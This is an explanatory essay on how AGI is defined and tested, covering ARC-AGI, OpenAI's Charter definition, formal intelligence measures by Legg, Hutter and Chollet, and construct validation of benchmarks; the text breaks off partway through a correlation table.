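# Definitions of AGI, the tests used to detect it, and how several tests together can resist gaming

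## Definition, construct, assay and benchmark

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could only play chess. Some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a 1997 definition under which an AGI would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs human intelligence. Several companies now intend to build AGI but disagree on what it is.

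A definition of AGI specifies a property. A test gives evidence about whether a system has that property, but a system can pass the test without having it. Public arguments about AGI often confuse the two. When a model does very well on a set of puzzles and someone replies "that isn't AGI", they may think the puzzles are poor evidence, or they may have a different property in mind. Better puzzles might answer the first objection, but they can't settle which property "AGI" should name.

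### From a definition to a verdict

Diagnosing an infection is a familiar example of these steps. A doctor wants to know whether a child has an infection, which roughly means that microbes have entered the child's body and are multiplying there. She cannot see this at the bedside, so she looks for signs such as fever. She decides to put a thermometer under the child's tongue and to count 38 °C or more as a fever. The thermometer shows 38.6 °C. She considers that reading along with the child's sore throat and the news that half the class is ill, and diagnoses an infection.

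In this example, infection is the *construct*, a property that people infer from several kinds of evidence because they cannot observe it directly. The analogy is imperfect because a laboratory can often confirm an infection by growing the microbe, but no laboratory has an equivalent test for general intelligence. *Operationalisation* means choosing a concrete procedure to stand for the construct, here the thermometer and the cut-off. The reading of 38.6 is the score, and the diagnosis is the verdict.

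The same steps appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports how an OpenAI model did in 2026 on a set of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize is a nonprofit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. Its construct is how efficiently a system learns new skills. To operationalise it, ARC Prize built small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, and ARC Prize compares a model's actions with that number. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize called this "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra is AGI.

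ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. An *assay* is a procedure that gives evidence of a property by responding to it, but does not define the property. Litmus paper is an assay for acid, but chemists do not define an acid as whatever turns litmus red. A benchmark can rank models quite reliably and still be a poor assay of general intelligence.

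Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, and it determines the model's tools, its input and what it retains between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and is hard to interpret unless the harness is reported.

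Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a version of this chain from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring concepts such as democracy and ideology. They start from a "background concept", meaning everything people associate with a word, and narrow it to an explicit definition before anyone builds an instrument. One of their examples is text that demeans social groups. A researcher would pick the groups and list the linguistic patterns that count, such as comparing a group to an animal, before deciding who should read the text and tally the patterns. People can then argue about the definition separately from the instrument. If nobody writes the definition down, the choices behind it are visible only in the scoring code, where few people outside machine learning will find them.

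### Three definitions in use

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability of a system "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises Chollet's 2019 argument for this focus on learning: benchmark performance measures skill, and a developer can produce skill with enough training data. On this view, a program that plays superb chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after twenty.

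Since publishing its Charter in 2018, OpenAI has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets no limit on the data or money used to train a system. It does require autonomy, so a tool that needs a person at every step would not qualify.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% "signifies AGI". GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new information in long-term memory. Hendrycks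 and colleagues say that they mean human-level AI and that their score does not directly predict automation.

A system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a company trains software on millions of examples for each occupation, until the system does most paid work better than people do and without supervision. It would meet OpenAI's definition but fail ARC Prize's, because people don't need millions of examples to learn bookkeeping. A system that learns every skill as efficiently as a person but has only just been switched on would meet ARC Prize's definition. It would know less than a schoolchild, though, so it could not yet match a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires, or do most paid work, as OpenAI's requires. A system with full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery could still fail OpenAI's definition, because a well-educated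 adult cannot usually perform surgery or rewire a house, and the battery deliberately omits motor skills.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper tested this claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions that require a full cognitive profile or efficient learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The individual verdicts carry little weight today because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and the models are now old, but the disagreement among them is useful because the evidence was the same each time.

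Astra's launch left a similar gap. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores are evidence about how efficiently it learns. But Elias Mercer pointed out in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) that OpenAI's announcement included no result on GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Nobody could tell from the launch figures whether Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI. No test result can settle whether a system is AGI until people choose a definition.

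Choosing a definition of AGI doesn't settle how to test for it, as OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a contract term under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. A contract needs a criterion that lawyers can check, and "most economically valuable work" is hard to check. According to a December 2024 news report that Willison quotes, the companies had agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Microsoft (2025) later announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 the companies made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison took this to be the end of the clause.

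That September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). The Charter's wording had stayed the same throughout.

### Operationalism

This section has so far assumed that a score can measure something beyond itself, accurately or inaccurately. Operationalists question that assumption. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, worked at pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise new measures. In a 1927 book he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), was length. People measure a playing field with a ruler and the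 distance to the moon by timing light. Bridgman held that these two methods strictly define two concepts, which ought to have different names.

Psychologists had reached a similar position slightly earlier. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) complained that because intelligence tests produce numbers, people mistake them for something like a foot rule. He wrote that length, unlike intelligence, is a quality people have learned to isolate wherever it occurs. The psychologist Edwin Boring accepted this limitation in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), which he wrote before seeing Lippmann's series. He argued that there is still something stable to study, because people keep roughly the same rank when they repeat a test or take a different one, and that for the time being "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and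 a starting point, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

Defining AGI as whatever passes a certain test is attractive because, if everyone accepted the definition, running the test would quickly settle whether a system is AGI.

The standard objection to Bridgman's strict view is that it leaves nothing to correct when two thermometers disagree. Most people would conclude that at least one is wrong, but on his view each perfectly measures a different quantity. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the point in terms of validity, the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. If the method defines the concept, he argued, the method is automatically valid. The philosopher Carl Hempel added that concepts would multiply without end, and that scientists could not revise a criterion when they learned more.

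The history of the thermometer supports the critics. Early thermoscopes responded to both temperature and pressure, as Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, and scientists separated the two only because their understanding of heat and their instruments improved together. A strict operationalist would have had no reason to separate them. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his scale put one furnace at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that anyone who worked with silver crucibles had seen them melt soon after they glowed bright red, far below where Wedgwood's scale placed the melting point. Daniell's argument rested on knowledge about temperature that came from experience with fires and crucibles and did not depend on any particular thermometer.

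Bridgman replied that two procedures may measure the same property, but that his critics had to demonstrate this rather than assume it. Where both procedures apply and their results agree, scientists have a practical reason to keep one name, but Bridgman remained wary of inferring more than that. In 1938 he conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". Later psychologists kept a milder version of his view, in which an operational definition is a tool that researchers expect to revise.

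The milder version is hard to fault, and Bridgman's caution applies well to AGI. Nobody has shown that learning efficiency, paid work and a cognitive profile are measures of the same property. Aguilera Briones compares definitions based on task performance, cognitive profile and learning efficiency, and concludes that they are "three quantities". The strict version fails because, if AGI meant only passing some benchmark, a file containing the answers would be AGI, and we would have no grounds for calling that cheating.

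A critic who says a system passed a test by cheating, though, needs evidence from outside the test. Akbay argues that IQ research never found enough such evidence. Psychologists checked their tests against teachers' estimates and other tests, then refined the definition of intelligence to fit, and the most popular scales have changed little in a century. The tests became less biased and more reliable, but in Akbay's view psychologists learned very little from them about what intelligence is.

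### False positives, false negatives and what a pass means

A *false positive* is a pass by a system that lacks the property, and a *false negative* is a failure by a system that has it. Using temperature to test for infection can produce both errors, even when the thermometer is working properly. A child with heatstroke has a high temperature but no infection, and some elderly patients with serious infections have no fever. The thermometer reading can also be wrong, for instance when the child has just drunk hot tea, so a doctor has to check whether the reading is correct and then whether the temperature is a reliable sign of infection in that patient.

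*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, early 2025) gives several examples of how false positives might arise in tests of AI. In the first ARC-AGI test, a model had to complete a pattern of coloured squares. A system with enough computing power could generate every possible answer and select the best fit, which takes little of the flexible reasoning that the puzzles were meant to detect. OpenAI's model o3 solved more than a quarter of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath, but OpenAI had funded the collection and had access to the test data while it was developing o3.

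The article also describes a possible false negative. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, says that older language models could solve puzzles similar to ARC-AGI's with high accuracy when the grids were presented as text. If so, their poor scores on the original format may have reflected weak vision more than weak reasoning.

A harness can raise or lower a model's score. It may hide an ability the model has if it discards the model's reasoning after every move, or add an ability the model lacks if it supplies extra tools. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in another harness, which let the model write and run code, as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

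Doctors can count a fever test's errors because they can find out by other means which patients were infected, but there is no comparable way to find out whether a machine has general intelligence. Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a test's designers can at least confirm that people pass. ARC Prize did this and found that people can solve every one of its games. This guards against tasks that are impossible or badly explained, but it doesn't detect shortcuts that a machine can use and a person can't. Mitchell makes the same point about school and professional exams, where a machine's score does not imply the wider abilities that a human with the same score would have.

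Passing a test is *necessary* for AGI if every AGI would pass, so the test has no false negatives. Passing is *sufficient* if everything that passes is an AGI, so the test has no false positives. Whether passing is necessary or sufficient depends on the definition of AGI as well as on the test. ARC Prize treats passing ARC-AGI-3 as necessary but not sufficient. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, but it said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

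| Result | Whose definition | Necessary? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize | Yes: people can acquire the skill, so an AGI could too | No: the games are a small sample of human skills |
| Solving ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do | OpenAI | No: a system might do most paid work and be bad at the games | No: the games are not paid work |
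| Systems able to generate $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | No: competitors with equal systems could drive profits down | No: one popular, narrow product might earn as much |
| 100% on the ten abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, by stipulation | Yes, by stipulation |

Only people who accept the list of ten abilities will accept the stipulation in the last row. Someone who thinks the list omits part of what makes an educated adult versatile will see a score of 100% as another result that a system could reach without being AGI.

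## What is lost when a definition becomes a test

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI comes with its own test, a list of ten abilities. Other researchers have instead tried to define intelligence with a formula. A formula leaves little room for argument about wording, but two influential ones contain quantities that no computer can calculate. Anyone building a test from them must replace those quantities with something measurable, and each substitution changes which systems score well.

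### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 existing definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person at a keyboard. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

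One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that nearly any task fits this pattern of action, observation and reward.

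An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in each possible environment, added up, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever rule it uses to choose its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
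- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program has about a millionth.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which always lies between 0 and 1.

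There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. An agent that favors rules like that one will do badly in simple environments and lose much of its score.

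The formula also separates general ability from narrow skill. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue cannot do anything else. Legg and Hutter reason that a crude program that only kept statistics on which actions had led to reward would outscore it.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) points out that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between answers, whereas the environments are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) answers a similar objection. It argues that complex environments are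 so numerous that together they still carry substantial weight, and that we would doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who could not tie his shoes.

Nobody can calculate the weights. To find the shortest program for an environment, you have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never stop running. No general method can determine whether a program will eventually stop, a limit known as the halting problem, so you can never be sure you have found the shortest one. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also uncomputable.

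### The choice of machine

The score also depends on the choice of *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on that machine's programming language. If the language handles lists well, environments built from lists will have short programs and count for more. Any of these machines can imitate any other with a translator program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to K. But each added bit halves the weight, so even a 100-bit translator could shrink an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100.

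Hibbard showed how badly the choice of machine can skew the score. For any environment, such as chess, one can design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment and every other working program must begin with 21 zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all the other environments together have less than a millionth. An agent's score is roughly half its expected reward at chess, so Deep Blue would rate as highly intelligent.

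Hutter himself later helped to prove a stronger result. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that for any computable policy, such as doing nothing, they could construct a machine that gives a very large weight to an environment where the first departure from that policy leads to zero reward forever. On that machine, doing nothing scores as close as you like to the maximum. On other machines, AIXI, supposedly the perfect agent, scores close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

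They also showed that memorisation can earn a high score on any machine. In their version of the measure, later rewards count for less and less, so an agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score with a long enough table of what AIXI would do in its first moves. The table would be far too big to build, and Legg and Hutter had already said that they did not care how an agent works inside. Anyone who thinks a memorised table cannot be intelligent disagrees with the definition itself, and improving the test will not resolve that disagreement.

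One defence of the formula is that nobody would choose these machines in good faith. Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, and Legg and Hutter expected that swapping one simple machine for another would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But researchers have not found a satisfactory way to define which machines are natural. One proposal is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, though someone would still have to choose the standard.

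Legg and Hutter meant the formula as a definition rather than a test. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, roughly a sequence with no pattern. Nobody can check for every pattern, so people run a batch of statistical checks, and a sequence that passes may still have a pattern they miss. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter preferred to keep a strict definition and accept that any test of it would be flawed.

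### Sampled programs and games

Legg himself later built one of those flawed tests, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), with Veness in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

AIQ replaces the infinite sum with an average over a random sample of programs. The software picks a program's bits at random until the program is complete, so each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program. This roughly reproduces the weighting without computing K. However, the testers never learn how complex an environment is, only the length of one program that produces it. When they looked at programs of about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

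To avoid the halting problem, Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps to respond. This excludes environments that are simple to describe but slow to compute. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, though, and raising it had no measurable effect on the agents they tried.

Legg and Veness also had to drop the cap on total reward, because nobody can tell in advance whether a random program will stay within it. Instead, they run trials of a fixed length and count every reward equally. The length affects the ranking. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest in trials of 100,000 steps but did comparatively worse in shorter ones because it learns slowly. A tester who chooses short trials is in effect deciding that quick learners are more intelligent.

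Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight commands, as the reference machine and added a ninth command that produces random symbols. Almost any string of BF commands is a valid program, so programs are easy to sample. But a machine this simple favours small, abstract puzzles. Legg and Veness also considered a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. It would have been closer to the world that people care about, but they judged it much harder to build.

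The six agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, from a random agent, which scored zero, to MC-AIXI. The order stayed the same under small changes to the BF machine. Legg and Veness still called the dependence on the reference machine "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" and acknowledged that they had tried only one. When *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the experiment, the scores of four simple learning agents corresponded well with the originals, but MC-AIXI's did not.

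It is unclear whether people would do well on such a test. Legg and Veness mention a related experiment in which humans did no better than a basic learning algorithm in small, randomly structured environments. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They may be right, but the original definition gives no reason to expect humans to do well. Legg and Hutter had noted that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might score higher than humans.

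Schaul and colleagues proposed a test made of games, which are environments that people do care about. Like Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) in *Measuring universal intelligence*, they wanted an "anytime" test, which testers can stop whenever they like and which becomes more accurate the longer it runs. Software would sample games written in a special description language, again choosing simpler games more often. To measure a game's complexity, they replace K with the length of the game's description, even if a shorter one exists, plus the logarithm of its running time. This measure is computable, but it gives less weight to games that need a lot of computation, such as those with detailed physics.

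Schaul and colleagues also give the agent a time limit, arguing in effect that a practical test has to finish. Legg and Hutter's definition has no such limit, so two agents that make the same moves get the same score even if one needs a billion years per move. Legg and Hutter defended this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

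Under their rules, an agent first practises, then decides when to start the scored phase, after which it cannot return to practice. They chose this because an agent judged on its improvement could play badly on purpose at first, and one judged on its average over every attempt might play too cautiously to learn much. In the scored phase they average the reward over completed games, because a running total would favour agents that make random moves extremely fast.

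Choosing a description language here plays the same role as choosing a reference machine. The rules of noughts and crosses take two pages in the language used by Stanford University's General Game Playing Competition, but only six lines in another language, Ludi. Each extra bit in a game's description halves its weight, so the same game would count for far more in a test written in Ludi. Schaul and colleagues accept that a narrow language would test narrow skills, and suggest running several competitions in different languages. They only sketched their test and did not report trying it on any agent.

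### Chollet's formula

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) rejects measuring every possible mind on one scale. It argues that intelligence only makes sense relative to a range of tasks, and that for AI research the sensible range is what humans can do. Its formula scores how efficiently a system learns instead of how skilled it is, because a developer can raise skill by adding training data.

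In Chollet's set-up, a learning system goes through some training on a task and then produces a "skill program", a frozen set of instructions for doing the task. The training procedure for a neural network is a learning system in this sense, and the finished network is a skill program. Intelligence belongs to the procedure and skill belongs to the network. His formula, slightly simplified in its notation, is:

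I = average over tasks of ( ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) )

The tasks, which make up the system's *scope*, are those that it can learn and that people consider worth learning. The threshold θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω (omega) is the value people place on reaching it. C is a *curriculum*, one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that succeeds half the time loses about half its credit.

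GD, or *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of a good final solution that is still missing once you have the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training and whatever the developer built into the system. In Chollet's example, a learner labels points on a line as true or false. In training, the point at −0.75 is false and the point at 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

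Chollet's formula almost reverses Legg and Hutter's reasoning. They weight environments so that an agent gains by assuming the simplest explanation. His formula gives no credit for a task if the simplest program that worked in training also works afterwards, because generalization difficulty (GD) is then zero.

The denominator measures everything the system has to work with. P is *priors*, the share of the solution already present in the system before training. E is *experience*, the relevant new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Repeating a lesson adds nothing to E once the system has learned it, but a slow learner's E grows with each repetition and can rise above 1.

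Suppose systems A and B both learn a card game and reach the same standard every time. Set ω and θ to 1 for simplicity, and let GD be 0.6 and P be 0.1 for both. A learns everything the first time, so its E is 0.9. B needs to see most things about three times, so its E is 2.9. A's score is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.6, and B's is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 2.9), or 0.2. They would perform equally well in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure A is three times as intelligent at this game.

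The developer of a third system, C, wrote most of the winning strategy into it before training. C needs hardly any practice, so its E is 0.1, but its P is 0.9. It also has very little left to work out, so its GD might be 0.05. C scores 0.05, the lowest of the three, although it plays as well as the others and practised the least.

Nobody can measure these numbers for a real system, because GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs and so are uncomputable for the same reason as K. Legg and Veness had used sampling to estimate universal intelligence. Chollet instead designed a set of grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), under conditions meant to hold most of the formula's terms constant.

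| Term in the formula | What Chollet does with it in ARC |
|---|---|
| Skill (θ) | Measures it, all or nothing: a puzzle counts only if every answer is exactly right |
| Experience (E) | Fixes it within each puzzle, at about three worked examples, but leaves out what a system saw before the test |
| Priors (P) | Assumes a fixed set (objects, goals, small numbers, basic geometry) but does not measure what a system starts with |
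| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | Tries to keep it high by using unfamiliar puzzles, but puts no number on it |
| Curriculum (C) | Fixes it: everyone gets the same examples |
| Value (ω) | Fixes it: every puzzle counts the same |
| Scope | Narrows it to grid puzzles, with no data on how success carries over to other tasks |

The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the conditions in the table hold. If A and B had each seen a million similar puzzles before the test, their scores would rise, but the results would not show the added experience. Chollet guarded against this by keeping 200 of the 600 evaluation puzzles private, so that developers could not code in the answers to them. He also tried to choose tasks for which new examples are hard to generate, but developers can still train a system on other puzzles of the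 same kind.

Prior knowledge is similarly hard to control. Chollet says that two systems are only comparable if they can learn the same tasks, aim at the same level of skill and start with similar knowledge. Nobody can fully measure what a system knows at the start, so he states what knowledge the puzzles assume. He asks that systems with more built-in knowledge not take the test, but the scoring can't enforce this.

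Chollet acknowledged most of this. He wrote that he had not quantified generalisation difficulty or established that ARC scores predict anything else, and that the puzzles might have shortcuts. He also described a format closer to his formula, in which a test-taker could keep asking for new examples and would be scored on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 later moved in that direction by counting a player's actions.

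### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, gives a third kind of definition, with no formula and no test. It sorts systems by how well they perform and how general they are. It compares them with people who have the relevant skill, so adults who are literate and fluent in English set the standard for writing it.

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
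| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system can reach any of these levels on a narrow set of tasks or across a wide range of non-physical ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. "Competent AGI" means matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level comes closest to what many people have meant by AGI. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

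They do not say which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They give several reasons for not proposing a benchmark. Choosing the tasks is very complex, and they wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to take part. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they favour a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding. They also want tasks that people value in real life, including open-ended ones, and those are hard to score automatically. They expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also perform unevenly across tasks.

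These are good reasons not to rush out a benchmark, and the levels are useful without one. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot is AGI may find that one is thinking of level 1 and the other of level 3. Describing a system as expert at coding but only emerging at another task is also more informative than giving it a single label.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the pass mark and the choice of tasks. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85 out of 100 tasks is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80%, but not if it is 90%. On a different, equally reasonable list of 100 tasks, the same system could pass 95 or 60. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their placements are approximate and that unambiguous classification will need a standard benchmark. Until then, the ratings depend on judgement. For instance, they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert"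 on the grounds that it draws better than most people, but kept it out of the next level because of faults such as hands with the wrong number of fingers.

Even showing that a system is not an AGI at some level is harder than "Levels of AGI" suggests. The paper says it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But if the pass mark is below 100%, a system can fail some of those tasks and still qualify, so somebody has to decide how many failures to allow. A living benchmark makes this harder because testers keep adding tasks, so a system could count as a Competent AGI one year and no longer qualify the next, even if it hasn't changed.

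## How to check that a test measures what it is named for

In the 1950s, psychologists worked out how to check whether a test for a construct such as anxiety or intelligence measures what its name suggests, a process they call *construct validation*. AI researchers have started to borrow their methods because a benchmark named for "reasoning" or "planning" raises the same problem.

### A network of predictions

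Some tests are easy to check against a *criterion*, an outcome that people care about and can record separately from the test. For example, a driving school can compare learners' marks on a theory quiz with how well they later drive. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with tests that have no adequate criterion. The paper grew out of the work of an American Psychological Association committee that spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what research a test needs before publication.

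Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that there is no such pattern. This correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating, but one who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations. For example, the high scorers may just be more ambitious students, who take failure harder. If so, Cronbach and Meehl point out, the results should change if the researcher threatens the students' finances instead.

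In their account, a construct gets its meaning from the predictions that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called these connections a *nomological network*, from a Greek word for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). Researchers check a test by seeing whether its scores match the network's predictions.

Suppose a researcher writes 200 trip-planning problems for language models, with train times, budgets and museum opening hours, and says they measure planning. If she is right, trips with more stops should be harder, especially when each booking depends on the one before. Letting a model write down intermediate steps should raise its score. Replacing the real stations with invented ones should not change scores. If scores drop sharply, the models may have been recalling real timetables.

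A failed prediction doesn't always count against the test. If long trips turn out to be no harder than short ones, the problems may not require planning, the researcher may be wrong about planning, or she may have run a poor experiment in which the long trips happened to have fewer trains to choose from. Cronbach and Meehl reasonably allowed for all three explanations, but a researcher who always blames the theory or the experiment can defend a bad test forever. They therefore wanted researchers to state the network openly and tie it to observations, so that others could see which predictions had failed.

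AI researchers are borrowing this method from psychologists, who have mostly not used it themselves. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the advice to use such networks to quantify construct validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Kinds of validity

The committee had divided validity into four types, which Cronbach and Meehl list as predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Many researchers now treat construct validity as the overall question and the other kinds as evidence about it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, take this approach to language-model benchmarks. These are the main kinds of evidence, applied to the trip-planning benchmark:

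- *Content validity* means that the tasks cover every important part of the ability. Coping with a cancelled train is part of planning, so a benchmark in which nothing ever goes wrong is incomplete.
- *Convergent validity* means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Models that plan trips well should also be good at drawing up a hospital's shifts.
- *Discriminant validity* means that scores do not agree too closely with measures of different abilities. If the trip scores almost match the scores on a geography quiz, the benchmark may mostly test geography.
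- *Criterion validity* means that scores go along with an outcome outside the test. If a travel agency uses the models, the ones with higher scores should strand fewer customers. This is *concurrent* validity if the agency's records come from the same period as the test, and *predictive* validity if they come later.

A benchmark can do well on some of these and badly on others. The trip problems also have *face validity*, meaning they look like tests of planning. This is weak evidence that they measure planning, because they would look the same even if the models had memorised the timetables.

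### Two abilities and two formats

Convergent evidence can mislead. Two planning tests may agree because both measure planning, or because both reward models that are good at multiple-choice questions. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, presents this partly as an attempt to give researchers a practical procedure, which the nomological network lacked.

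Imagine that 100 language models take four tests. Two test arithmetic and two test reading, and each ability has one multiple-choice test and one with written answers. These invented correlations support the idea that the tests measure two abilities:

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Reading, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | Reading, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
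| Reading, multiple choice | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Arithmetic, written | **0.75** | 0.25 | (0.91) | |
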